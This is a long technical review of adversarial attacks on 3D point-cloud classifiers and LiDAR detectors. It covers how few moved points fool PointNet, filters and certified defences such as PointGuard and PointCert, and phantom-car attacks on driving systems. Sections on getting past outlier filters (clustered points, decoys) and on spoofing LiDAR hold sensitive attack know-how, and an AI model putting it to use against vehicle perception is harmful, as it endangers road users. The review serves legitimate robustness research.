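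Nobody has directly tested how easily moving one point to a random position fools each network, but the test would be simple. A researcher could move one point through a grid of positions around each object and record the predicted class at every position. A grid with 50 positions along each axis would take 125,000 runs per object. The share of positions that change the predicted class would measure how easy the network is to fool by luck.

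Zhao's team offer a different explanation, arguing that DGCNN finds neighbours across the whole cloud, so a disturbance spreads, while PointNet samples local points. But the original PointNet doesn't use neighbourhoods. The team took their networks from PyTorch Geometric, a software library whose PointNet layer pools over each point's neighbours, so their "PointNet" may have been closer to PointNet++. If so, the experiment compared two networks that group neighbours, and its low one-point success rates may not apply to the original PointNet.

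The team found the same ranking in segmentation, on indoor scans with 4,096 points each. Moving one point reduced DGCNN's accuracy from 86.9 to 63.1 per cent, but PointNet's only from 63.7 to 58.0. As they point out, PointNet had less accuracy to lose. The attack's success rate can also be misleading on its own. It was 26.8 per cent for PointNet, although accuracy fell by less than six percentage points, which means many of the changed labels must already have been wrong.

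The evidence favours Kim's ranking for attacks that keep the points close. When points can move any distance, a good search fools both networks on more than 90 per cent of objects by moving one point, and the ranking matters much less.

### Where do extra points stop helping?

SCP gives the clearest picture, because Tang and colleagues ran the same attack on PointNet with different limits on the number of points:

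| Points | Objects not fooled, ModelNet40 | Objects not fooled, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| about 30 | 0% | 0% |

On ModelNet40, moving five points instead of two cuts the attack's failures by five-sixths, to 2 per cent of objects. Moving about 30 points fools the classifier on those too, but the main benefit of the extra points is that the attack can move each point less. The largest displacement at about 30 points was roughly a twentieth of that at two.

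Zhao's team also report that untargeted attacks improve only slightly beyond 20 points, but they base this on DGCNN and ModelNet10, where the tuned attack already succeeded on 92 per cent of clouds with ten points. That left little room for improvement. Even their deliberately weak version, with ten steps of 0.05, succeeded on more than 70 per cent of clouds once it could move more than 15 points.

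On PointNet, the same attack's success rate keeps rising up to a much higher number of points. With ModelNet40, it rose 32 percentage points between ten and 100 points, about four between 100 and 150, and less than one between 150 and 200. With ModelNet10, it rose from 38 per cent at ten points to 82 per cent at 150. Twenty points is therefore not a general threshold. A weaker search needs more points to reach the same success rate, and its success rate levels off later.

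In Tang and colleagues' results, dense attacks changed about 17 to 30 times as many points as SCP, far short of the hundredfold difference (two orders of magnitude) that they claim. On PointNet with ModelNet40, the dense attacks changed between 670 and 1,003 points and SCP changed 34, a factor of about 20 to 30. On the other three networks, the dense attacks changed all 1,024 points and SCP changed 49 to 62, a factor of about 17 to 21. A ten-point attack on PointNet would come close to the claimed difference, and it still fools the network on 98.7 per cent of objects.

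### How much harder are targeted attacks?

For targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues picked a wrong class at random for each object. They report these success rates:

| Points | Version | PointNet, ModelNet10 | DGCNN, ModelNet10 | PointNet, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient | 5.8% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | Evolution | 10.9% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 | Gradient | 16.2% | 66.5% | 35.8% | 69.6% |
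| 10 | Evolution | 14.0% | 63.4% | 37.7% | 48.5% |
| 150 | Gradient | 23.9% | 81.2% | 43.1% | 85.0% |
| 150 | Evolution | 33.9% | 73.3% | 65.8% | 79.2% |

All 24 figures are lower than the corresponding untargeted ones, but they are probably still too high. When the gradient version moved 150 points against DGCNN on ModelNet40, the network still classified 15 per cent of the clouds correctly, and the paper counts the other 85 per cent as successes. If success meant reaching the chosen class, then no cloud was assigned to any of the other 38 wrong classes. Across the whole set, accuracy and success rate always add up to at least 93 per cent.

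The most likely explanation is that the team counted any changed answer as a success here too. This matches the paper's general definition of success rate, which doesn't mention the target. The true targeted rates would then be lower, but the published figures don't show by how much.

For single-point attacks, the team again chose the step sizes on PointNet and ModelNet10, using 0.5 for untargeted attacks and 0.02 for targeted ones. The 3.9 per cent on DGCNN with ModelNet40 may be partly due to a step size poorly suited to that model and dataset.

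Tan and Kotthaus provide a clearer measurement, because they required the target class to have the highest score. They attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 with three kinds of target:

| Target class | Success with one point | Success with Critical Traversal | Average points, Critical Traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's second choice | 58.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Random wrong class | 20.9% | 97.7% | 10 |
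| Network's last choice | 6.3% | 99.0% | 13 |

A one-point attack on PointNet succeeds 98.7 per cent of the time when any wrong class will do, but 20.9 per cent of the time when the target class is random, so the attacker has little control over which wrong class the model returns. The success rate is nine times as high for the easiest target as for the hardest.

With a few more points, an attacker can usually choose which wrong class the classifier gives. The Critical Traversal Attack used an average of 13 points, about 1.3 per cent of the cloud, to make PointNet output even the class it had scored as least likely on 99 per cent of objects. Like the one-point version, the attack can move those points a long way.

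## How far must the points move, and can filtering catch them?

The fewer points an attack moves, the farther it has to move each one. On PointNet, Tan and Kotthaus's One Point Attack leaves its point about 0.86 units from an object whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Kim's attack moves an average of 36 points and has a Hausdorff distance of 0.019. Kim's objects are scaled to a unit cube, so that distance could be up to about 0.04 on Tan and Kotthaus's scale, which is still about a twentieth of 0.86.

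Those two attacks also search differently. To see the trade itself, it is better to run one attack under several limits, as Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, did. Their white-box attack adds points instead of moving them, with a fixed limit on how many it adds and how far each may be from the nearest original point. It copies the points with the largest gradients and moves the copies in steps that start at 0.1 and gradually shrink. After each step, it pulls back any copy that has gone too far. These are the untargeted success rates on ModelNet40:

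| Points added | Distance limit | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |

Doubling the distance limit helped about as much as quadrupling the number of points, and on PointNet it helped more. With a limit of 0.05, the attack needed 200 points to reach 88.4 per cent on PointNet, eight times as many as with a limit of 0.1. Both limits are tight, since neighbouring points on these objects are about 0.05 apart on average.

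Tang and colleagues report the same kind of trade for SCP on PointNet. Their Hausdorff distance falls from 0.061 with two points to 0.003 with about 30. However, these figures are probably squared distances, because they don't fit the total displacement that the team also reports (the square root of the sum of all the squared moves). Dividing that total by the square root of the number of points gives a typical move per point:

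| Points | Reported Hausdorff distance | Its square root | Total displacement | Typical move per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| about 30 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The original points are about 0.05 apart, so thirty points that typically move 0.09 could hardly all end up within 0.003 of an original point. The square roots of the reported distances are much more plausible. If those are right, the farthest point in the 30-point attack is about a quarter as far out as in the two-point attack, rather than a twentieth. Kim's printed formula uses plain distances, so SCP's ten points probably moved much farther than Kim's 36, even though both attacks have a reported distance of 0.019.

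The total displacement barely changes with the number of points moved. SCP seems to need a total of roughly half a unit to fool PointNet.

### Step sizes in the nudge attack

Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern when they tuned their gradient attack on PointNet and ModelNet10. For untargeted attacks, the best step size shrank as the point budget grew. The table adds the displacements they later measured on ModelNet40 with these settings:

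| Points | Best step size | Number of steps | Total displacement | Typical move per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 5.29 | 0.43 |

When an attack moves only one point, that point has to reach a position where it can outweigh the rest of the cloud, and large steps help it cross regions where the gradient isn't useful. When the attack moves 150 points, many small changes add up, and large steps are more likely to overshoot.

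A step of 0.5 along all three axes moves a point by 0.87, so the single point ended up about two such steps from its start. Since the attack ran for 500 steps, the point must have gone back and forth or stopped when its gradient vanished. Even with 150 points, the typical move was 0.43, far more than in SCP, because the nudge algorithm doesn't penalise distance.

The pattern doesn't hold for targeted attacks, where the best step size was 0.02 for one point and 0.5 for both 10 and 150 points. But the one-point targeted attack succeeded on only about 6 per cent of clouds, so there were few successes to use in choosing its step size.

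### Deleting the points farthest from the centre

A point that has moved far from the object is easy to find, and deleting it usually undoes the attack, since PointNet loses little accuracy when points are missing.

Zhao's team tested a very simple filter that centres the cloud and deletes a set number of the points farthest from the centre. Against PointNet on ModelNet10, the filter cut the nudge attack's success rate from 38 to about 20 per cent when the attack moved ten points, and from 82 to about 70 per cent when it moved 150.

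The team call this defence a strawman, and give four reasons to doubt that better filters would stop every attack:

- Deleting more points brings smaller and smaller gains.
- Each deletion costs accuracy on clean objects.
- The attacks that remain are still frequent enough to matter.
- The test used clean CAD models, and the noise in real LiDAR scans could hide an attacker's points.

The first three come from measurements of a filter that removes the points farthest from the centre. Distance from the centre is a poor guide to whether a point belongs to the surface. The filter would remove the tips of an aeroplane's wings early on but keep a stray point floating between the legs of a table. The argument about noise is more general, because any filter has to allow for normal sensor error.

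### Statistical outlier removal

A better test is whether a point has close neighbours. Statistical outlier removal, which engineers already used to clean up scanner data, computes the average distance from each point to its k nearest neighbours:

$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in \mathrm{knn}(x_i,k)}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

Statistical outlier removal computes each point's average distance d_i to its k nearest neighbours. It keeps the point only if d_i is below d̄ + ασ, where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used this filter to defend against attacks, with k = 2 and α = 1.1.

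Suppose the distances in a clean cloud average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts the cut-off at 0.082. An attacker then moves one point 0.86 away from the object. This raises the mean and the standard deviation, but the cut-off rises only to about 0.096, and the point's distance is still nine times that.

The filter also deletes some genuine points. If the distances followed a bell curve, a cut-off 1.1 standard deviations above the mean would remove about 14 per cent of a clean cloud. Losing these points lowers PointNet's accuracy less than one might expect.

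Arya and colleagues provide the most useful test against an attack with few points. Their filter used ten neighbours and a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean. They also tested salient point removal, which deletes the 200 points with the largest influence on the network's output according to its gradients. These are the success rates on PointNet with ModelNet40:

| Points added | Distance limit | No defence | Outlier removal | Salient point removal |
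|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | not reported | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 36.5% | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.025 | not reported | 28.0% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 77.6% | 31.8% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.5% | 8.5% |

With 25 points, moving them the longer distance works best on an undefended network but worst against outlier removal. An attacker who expects the filter does better by keeping the points closer to the surface, but then succeeds on only 13 per cent of objects. Arya's team explain that a few added points barely change the average distance used to set the filter's cut-off. With 100 points, the attacker succeeds on 32 per cent.

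Salient point removal did even better in most of these tests, though it removes almost a fifth of the cloud's points. It worked less well against an older attack that adds points along short sticks protruding from the surface. That attack still succeeded 13.7 per cent of the time with 100 points. When the filter deletes the tip of a stick, the next point along takes its place.

Tang and colleagues did not test their 2025 sparse attack against any defence. If the square roots give the true distances, a filter with the cut-off of 0.082 from the example above would delete at least the farthest point in SCP's attacks with 2, 5, 10 and 20 points. The version with about 30 points might get through. Running the filter on the clouds they had already generated would show whether this is right, and would take little computation.

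### Rebuilding the surface

Some defences try to repair the cloud after filtering. DUP-Net passes the remaining points to an upsampling network trained on other 3D models, and the classifier receives 2,048 points instead of the original 1,024. The network's training penalises new points that stray from the surface or bunch together.

Zhou and colleagues report that their best defence eliminated 83.8 per cent of the successful point-shifting attacks by Xiang's team and 50.0 per cent of the successful point-adding ones. The second figure is more relevant to attacks that change few points, because the point-adding attack adds only a few dozen and keeps them near the surface. The defence eliminated only 9.0 per cent of successful attacks that delete 200 points, because those attacks create no outliers to remove.

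Most of DUP-Net's protection comes from the filter. Sun and colleagues tested PointNet against a dense attack that did not take the defence into account. PointNet's accuracy was 0 per cent with no defence, 23.9 per cent with the upsampler alone and 84.5 per cent with both the upsampler and the filter. The full defence lowered accuracy on clean objects only slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent.

IF-Defense also starts by removing outliers. As Naderi and Bajić describe it, the method then uses a separate network to estimate the object's surface and moves the remaining points towards it, while spreading them out evenly. This might help against a few stray points that escape the filter, since it would pull them back towards the surface. Neither Zhao's team nor Tang's tested their attacks against IF-Defense.

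Filters do much worse when the whole surface bends smoothly. Lou, Jia and colleagues, in *Hide in Thicket*, a 2024 conference paper, present HiT-ADV, an attack that pushes on selected parts of an object and moves the surrounding points along with them. It prefers areas where the surface is already complicated and people are less likely to notice a change. The team compared it with nine other attacks, all without a small point budget. Three of the ten show the range of success rates on ModelNet40:

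| Attack | PointNet, outlier removal | PointNet, DUP-Net | DGCNN, outlier removal | DGCNN, DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang's team | 24.3% | 14.0% | 43.1% | 52.3% |
| AOF | 86.2% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 60.2% |
| HiT-ADV | 87.9% | 72.3% | 84.0% | 92.4% |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 97 per cent of objects without a defence. AOF changes the cloud's low frequencies, so like HiT-ADV it creates few isolated points. On DGCNN, two of the three attacks succeeded more often against outlier removal plus the upsampler than against outlier removal alone. These results count against filtering in general, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that move only a few points, because an attacker with ten points can't bend a whole surface. Tang's group has also moved towards deformation, and cites one of its own 2025 papers, which calls its deformation attack "undefendable" in the title.

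### Attackers who allow for the filter

Lou and colleagues computed every attack on an undefended network before applying the filters. A white-box attacker who knows about the defence would include it when computing the attack, which can completely change the result.

Zhou and colleagues had seen an advantage in outlier removal not being differentiable. A point is either kept or deleted, so the attacker can't calculate a gradient through the decision. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the filter as a mask. At each step, their attack checks which points the filter would keep, passes the gradient through those points unchanged and ignores the rest. DUP-Net's accuracy fell from 84.5 per cent to zero, although the defence roughly doubled the total distance the attacker had to move the points, from 0.77 to 1.62.

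This adaptation was often unnecessary. A "naive" attack that could shift each coordinate by at most 0.01 reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4 per cent. The upsampler was sensitive to moves this small, which create hardly any outliers.

Ma and colleagues took another route with their Joint Gradient Based Attack, which Naderi and Bajić include in their survey. It tries to increase the network's error on two versions of the cloud at once, one before outlier removal and one after:

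$$\max_\eta\; J\big(f(P+\eta),y\big)+\lambda\,J\big(f(S(P+\eta)),y\big)$$

Here η is the change to the cloud, S is the filter and λ sets how much weight the filtered version gets. The attack limits the total displacement but not the number of points it moves.

These are dense attacks, which can spread a small change over the whole surface. An attacker who moves only one point can't do this. A short move rarely changes the classifier's answer, and a long one makes the point an outlier. But with a few more points, the attacker could exploit how the filter defines an outlier.

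With k = 2, the filter uses only a point's two nearest neighbours. If an attacker moves three points to almost the same position, each has the other two right beside it, so all three pass, however far they are from the object. Max pooling would give nearly the same summary for three points in one place as for one, so the attack should work about as well as the One Point Attack does without a filter. In general, a filter with k neighbours raises the number of points needed for a long-distance attack from one to k + 1, so raising k to 10 would make the attacker use 11. A defender could respond by deleting any small group of points that is separate from the main object, but this would also remove real parts of the object that gaps in the scan had separated from the rest.

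An attack that uses a decoy would need even fewer points. The cut-off depends on the mean and standard deviation, and one extreme value can inflate both. In the earlier example, a decoy 25 units from the object would raise the cut-off from 0.082 to about 0.94, so the filter would delete the decoy but keep a second point 0.86 from the surface. Basing the cut-off on the median would prevent this. The effects of both tricks were calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments, and DUP-Net's upsampler or the surface repair in IF-Defense might still weaken them.

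Deleting points at random avoids the need to define an outlier. Naderi and Bajić describe a common version that drops 500 points. If the cloud has 1,024 points, a single adversarial point survives 51 per cent of the time. At least one of three survives 88 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten almost always does. A single random deletion is therefore a weak defence unless the attack changes very few points, but provable defences extend the idea by combining the classifier's predictions on many random samples.

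## Can a classifier be guaranteed to withstand a given number of changed points?

A successful attack shows that changing a certain number of points can change a classifier's answer on some object, but a failed attack proves little. Ruling out every attack requires a certificate, which is a proof that changing up to a given number of points cannot alter the answer, wherever the attacker puts them.

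Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, published the first certificate of this kind for point clouds. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, followed with a different method. Both teams count the changes between an original cloud P and an altered cloud P′ in the same way:

$$d(P,P')=\max(|P|,|P'|)-|P\cap P'|$$

Here |P| is the number of points in P, and P ∩ P′ contains the points that the two clouds share. If an attacker modifies three points of a 1,024-point cloud and adds two, the altered cloud has 1,026 points and shares 1,021 with the original, so d is 5. Deleting one point and adding another counts as a single change, because it has the same result as moving one. How far a point moves does not affect d.

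A cloud's certified perturbation size is the largest number of changes for which the classifier's answer provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at r points is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least r. The label must be correct because wrong answers can also be certified. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that changes r points, whereas testing one such attack gives only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest one.

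### PointGuard: a vote over random subsamples

PointGuard draws k points at random from the cloud, has the network classify only that small subsample, and repeats this many times. It outputs the class with the most votes. If the attacker has changed only a few points, most of the subsamples contain none of them.

Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, each subsample has 16, and an attacker modifies 10 points. The share of subsamples that contain no modified point is

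$$\binom{1014}{16}\Big/\binom{1024}{16}\approx 0.854$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most 14.6 per cent of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the winning class to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by twice that, about 29 percentage points. If "chair" had 60 per cent of the votes and "stool" had 25, the lead was 35 percentage points, so "chair" still wins. The same lead guarantees this result for up to 12 modified points, but not for 13.

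For a cloud of n points, r modifications and vote shares p₁ and p₂ for the top two classes, the general condition is

$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}<\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

Adding or deleting points does less damage. A lead of 0.17 is enough to withstand ten added points, and a lead of 0.15 is enough for ten deleted points. Deletion removes votes from the winning class but gives the runner-up no new ones.

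A smaller subsample size k makes the vote harder to attack but the individual votes less accurate. With 64 points per subsample, the network has more information, but only 52 per cent of subsamples would contain none of the ten modified points, and the winning class would need a lead of 0.95.

### PointCert: a vote over separate parts

In PointGuard, one changed point can appear in many subsamples. PointCert instead divides the cloud into m parts that share no points, and the network votes once on each non-empty part. To assign a point to a part, PointCert writes the point's coordinates as text, runs the text through a hash function (a fixed procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number), and takes the remainder after dividing by m. The same coordinates always lead to the same part, regardless of the order of the points, so an attacker gains nothing by reordering them.

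An added or deleted point affects one part. A modified point can affect two, the part it left and the part it joined. Write τ for this number, M_y for the winner's votes and M_l for the votes of another class l. After t changes, the winner has at least M_y − τt votes and class l has at most M_l + τt. The answer is safe as long as the first number is still larger, which gives a certified perturbation size of

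$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{M_y-\max_{l\neq y}\big(M_l+\mathbb{1}[y>l]\big)}{2\tau}\right\rfloor$$

The term 𝟙[y > l] handles ties. PointCert gives a tied vote to the class with the lower class number, so a winner with a higher class number than its rival needs one extra vote. Suppose "chair" has 240 votes out of 400 and the runner-up, "stool", has 80. If "chair" has the lower class number, its lead is 160, and the answer withstands up to 80 added or deleted points, or up to 40 modified ones.

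An attacker can also run the hash function, and could adjust a point's last decimals until the point lands in a chosen part. The bound already allows for this because it assumes that every change does as much harm as possible. For the same reason, both certificates may understate how many changed points a particular network can withstand. Each team proves that its bound is tight, meaning that no larger number would be safe for every possible network.

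### Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees

A 1,024-point cloud has about 6 × 10³⁴ subsamples of 16 points, so PointGuard cannot collect every vote. Liu, Jia and Gong instead draw 10,000 subsamples and calculate a lower limit for the winner's share of the votes and an upper limit for the runner-up's. They set the chance that any of these limits is wrong to at most 0.0001 per cloud, so an unlucky draw can still produce a certificate that is too large.

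Chance also affects the classifier's prediction on an attacked cloud. The theorem covers the vote over all possible subsamples, so if an attack has reduced the winner's lead almost to zero, a vote over 10,000 randomly drawn subsamples could still produce a different winner.

PointCert counts every vote, so its certificate involves no chance. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that this matters for systems that classify constantly. With an error probability of 0.001, a probabilistic method could issue a wrong certificate about once in every 1,000 classifications. The defender can't tell which certificates to distrust, although an attacker may not have found the change that defeats a wrong one.

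Fixing PointGuard's random numbers in advance would make it deterministic, but Zhang's team found that this gave low certified accuracy. In the worst case, a single added point could influence all the fixed subsamples. PointCert prevents this by dividing the point cloud into separate parts.

### How much accuracy can the two methods certify?

The PointGuard results below are for PointNet on ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per cloud and 16 per subsample. The required leads follow from the formulas. The last column gives accuracy measured under a particular attack. Its first row is for plain PointNet, and the others are for DUP-Net, the filter-and-upsample defence.

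| Change to each cloud | Lead needed | PointGuard, certified accuracy | Comparison, measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points modified | 0.42 | 69.7% | PointNet 0% |
| 50 points deleted | 0.33 | 73.4% | DUP-Net 76.1% |
| 100 points deleted | 0.55 | 64.3% | DUP-Net 67.7% |
| 150 points deleted | 0.71 | 53.5% | DUP-Net 57.7% |

PointGuard's certified accuracy is only three or four percentage points below DUP-Net's measured accuracy, which a stronger attack could lower. Apart from the small chance of error, no attack that deletes the same number of points can push PointGuard's accuracy below the certified figure.

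The table also implies that certified accuracy must be at least 53.5 per cent at 54 modified points, because any cloud with a lead of 0.71 is safe against that many. At 87 modified points it must be zero, because even a unanimous vote would not be enough to guarantee the classification.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 clouds with 10,000 points, divided into 400 parts of about 25 points each. Certified accuracy was 79 per cent when the attacker could change any 50 points. By the formula, the clouds certified against 50 changes are also safe against 100 added or 100 deleted points. With 400 parts, PointCert cannot certify any cloud against more than 100 modified points or 200 added or deleted points.

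They report that PointGuard's certified accuracy at 50 changed points was 0, but this result depends on the subsample size they gave it. They chose 256 points so that PointGuard would match PointCert's accuracy without an attack. These are the leads that each method needs when an attacker modifies 50 of 10,000 points:

| Method | Points per vote | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| PointCert, 400 parts | about 25 | 0.50 |
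| PointGuard | 25 | 0.24 |
| PointGuard | 256 | 1.45 |

With 256-point subsamples, PointGuard needed a lead greater than 1, which is impossible, so it was bound to score zero however accurate the network was. If its subsamples were as small as PointCert's parts, it would need only half the lead that PointCert needs.

Zhang's team also tested smaller subsamples. With very small ones, PointGuard tolerated more changed points than with larger ones, but its accuracy without an attack was much lower than PointCert's. They attribute this lower accuracy to the cautious limits placed on the vote shares. With 10,000 subsamples, however, those limits differ from the observed shares by little more than two percentage points, which should matter only in close votes. A hashed part of 25 points is also much like a random subsample of 25, so it is surprising that PointGuard needed ten times as many points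 per vote to reach the same accuracy. PointCert's deterministic guarantee is a real advantage, but the evidence that PointCert can certify more points is weaker than the comparison of 79 per cent with zero suggests.

Both teams also tested randomized smoothing, the usual certificate for image classifiers. It adds random noise to every point, classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority vote. It certified no clouds at 30 modified points in the first study or at 50 in the second. Smoothing guarantees a prediction only up to a limited total displacement of the points. With the noise level in the PointGuard study and 10,000 copies, that limit could be at most about 1.5 units, but a single point can move up to 3.46 units across the cube that encloses a ModelNet40 object.

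### The cost in accuracy, training and computing time

Without an attack, PointGuard is slightly less accurate than the undefended network. The number of parts creates a similar trade-off in PointCert. Using fewer parts gives the network more points for each vote and improves accuracy on unaltered clouds, but each changed point affects a larger share of the votes.

A PointNet trained on whole objects does poorly on 16 or 25 scattered points, and both teams got much better certificates by training it on such small sets. A customer who buys a finished network may be unable to retrain it, so Zhang, Jia and colleagues put a second network in front of it to fill in the missing surface. They trained this second network both to reconstruct the shape and to produce shapes that the purchased network would classify correctly. Certified accuracy was higher than with the purchased network alone, but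 lower than with retraining on small sets of points.

PointGuard's 10,000 subsamples contain 160,000 points, 78 times the 2,048 in the original cloud, and each subsample needs its own pass through the final layers. PointCert processes every point once, in 400 small batches, and takes under 0.51 seconds per cloud. That is practical for checking stored objects but probably too slow for driving, because car LiDARs commonly complete ten or more sweeps a second, and each sweep can contain many objects.

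Neither method helps much against dense attacks, because every point that moves counts as changed, however short the move.

### Why one point can still fool the network inside

The certificates for dozens of points apply to the voting classifier, so they don't conflict with the attacks that fool PointNet on almost every object by moving one point. Those attacks were run on plain networks that process the whole cloud at once. Zhang, Jia and colleagues themselves found that adding or modifying one point out of 10,000 substantially reduced the accuracy of an undefended network.

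Voting leaves max pooling in place, so a stray point may still change the network's answer on every fragment that contains it. But with 16-point subsamples from a 1,024-point cloud, only 1.6 per cent of the fragments contain a given point, and in PointCert a stray point affects at most two of the 400 parts. Voting therefore limits the influence of one point, however extreme its features, much as median pooling does inside the network.

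A plain PointNet can be certified, but only against much smaller changes. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) presents MaxLin, which computes linear upper and lower bounds on the output of max pooling. Its tests on ModelNet40 include PointNets that take only 16 input points, and allow every coordinate of every point to shift at once by up to 0.005. The One Point Attack moves its one point more than a hundred times as far.

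### Newer certificates and driving systems

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) limits the total displacement instead of the number of points. Its method, FreqCert, splits the shape into low and high frequencies, as *3DHacker* does. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each centred on a different range of frequencies, and takes a vote. Zhou, Wang and Chen report certificates on ModelNet40 for total displacements up to about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. SCP, the sparse attack by Tang's team, needs a total displacement of roughly 0.5 to fool PointNet, about four times the most that FreqCert certifies.

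The FreqCert theorem also seems to need a limit on how much the network's output can change when points move slightly. It shows that a small enough displacement leaves the groups' membership unchanged, and concludes that no group's label can change. But the points within a group have still moved, and without such a limit the network might classify the group differently.

Two other methods deal with tasks closer to driving. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) extend random subsampling to systems with several sensors and set a separate limit on changes to each sensor's data. They tested it on road segmentation, where a network uses a colour image and a depth image to label each pixel as road or not road. Each vote uses 9,000 of the 465,750 colour pixels and 1,000 of the depth pixels. At these settings, even a unanimous vote could not withstand more than about 320 changed depth pixels,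 or 0.07 per cent of the depth image. The method certifies pixel labels and does not detect cars.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, do certify driving detectors, but against a different kind of change. Their attacker turns the car ahead or places it at a different distance, and every reading from that car changes accordingly. The method adds noise to the camera image and the point cloud, takes the median of the detector's outputs, and covers the possible angles or distances in tiny steps. The team tested it on 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The figures below are the certified share of scenes in which the detector finds the car with a confidence of at least 0.8:

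| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 10° | Turned up to 30° | 10–11 m away | 10–15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 75.8% | 64.5% | 27.4% |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7% | 50.0% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 100% | 54.8% | 0% |

When Huang and colleagues tested the noise-protected version of SECOND directly, it also failed to reach the required confidence in any scene under attack, so its zeros are not the result of an overly cautious proof. Its boxes were often accurate, but its confidence in them was too low.

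In principle, the same noise-based calculation could cover a few displaced LiDAR points. With the noise used for the rotation tests, if one point moved by 0.25 units, the guarantee would use the 16th percentile of the detector's outputs instead of the median. If the point moved by one unit, the guarantee would need the 0.003rd percentile, which the team's 1,000 noisy samples per step are too few to estimate.

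None of these methods certifies a LiDAR detector against a set number of changed points. PointGuard's approach is hard to transfer to detectors, because each vote would be a list of boxes, and these would need matching across votes. Subsampling could also remove important objects. If a distant car returns 20 points and each vote uses 1 per cent of the scan, about four-fifths of the votes would contain no points from the car.

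## How many points does it take to fool a driving system's object detector?

About 60 added points, suitably arranged, made several older detectors report a car on an empty stretch of road. Hiding a real car takes more points, and in one 2026 test, hiding nine in ten cars a few metres away took 1,200 altered points. These counts aren't directly comparable with those for the one-point attacks on PointNet, because a detector has to find objects as well as name them. The attacker also usually wants to create a phantom object or hide a real one, since making the detector report a van instead of a car would rarely change how the vehicle drives.

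"Ten points" can therefore mean different things for different attacks. On ModelNet40, it means moving ten of an object's 1,024 points. A phantom attack adds ten points where there is no object. A hiding attack removes or shifts ten points of a real object, or adds ten near it.

Many detectors also limit how far a stray point's influence reaches. PointPillars and SECOND, two of the most common, divide the scene into cells and compute features for each cell. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that VoxelNet, an early detector of this kind, runs a small PointNet in every cell. One point can still dominate the max pooling inside its own cell. But if an attacker moves it several metres away from a car, it lands in a different cell and is no longer pooled with the car's points. The One Point Attack usually succeeds by moving its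 point far from the object, and this method has no direct equivalent against these detectors.

### How many points does a car return?

A LiDAR's beams spread out with distance, so a far car returns fewer points than a near one. Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres, the gaps between them are about 0.17 metres horizontally and 0.35 metres vertically. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would then return about 40 points, in roughly ten columns and four rows. Ten points would be a quarter of the points on that car, compared with 1 per cent of those in a benchmark object.

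| Distance to the car | Points from its rear | Ten points as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m | about 2,300 | 0.4% |
| 25 m | about 180 | 6% |
| 50 m | about 40 | 25% |

The estimate for the nearest car fits real data. According to Sun and colleagues, a car five to eight metres ahead has around 2,000 points in KITTI, a widely used collection of labelled street scans. A convincing phantom car would need only about 40 points at 50 metres, but thousands just ahead of the bumper. A nearby phantom is more useful to an attacker because it leaves the driving system no time to do anything but brake.

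### Phantom cars just ahead

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to produce such a phantom in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They inserted spoofed points into stored scans from a real drive. Apollo detected no obstacle when they replayed recorded spoofed points, turned those points to 100 different angles around the car, or tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each.

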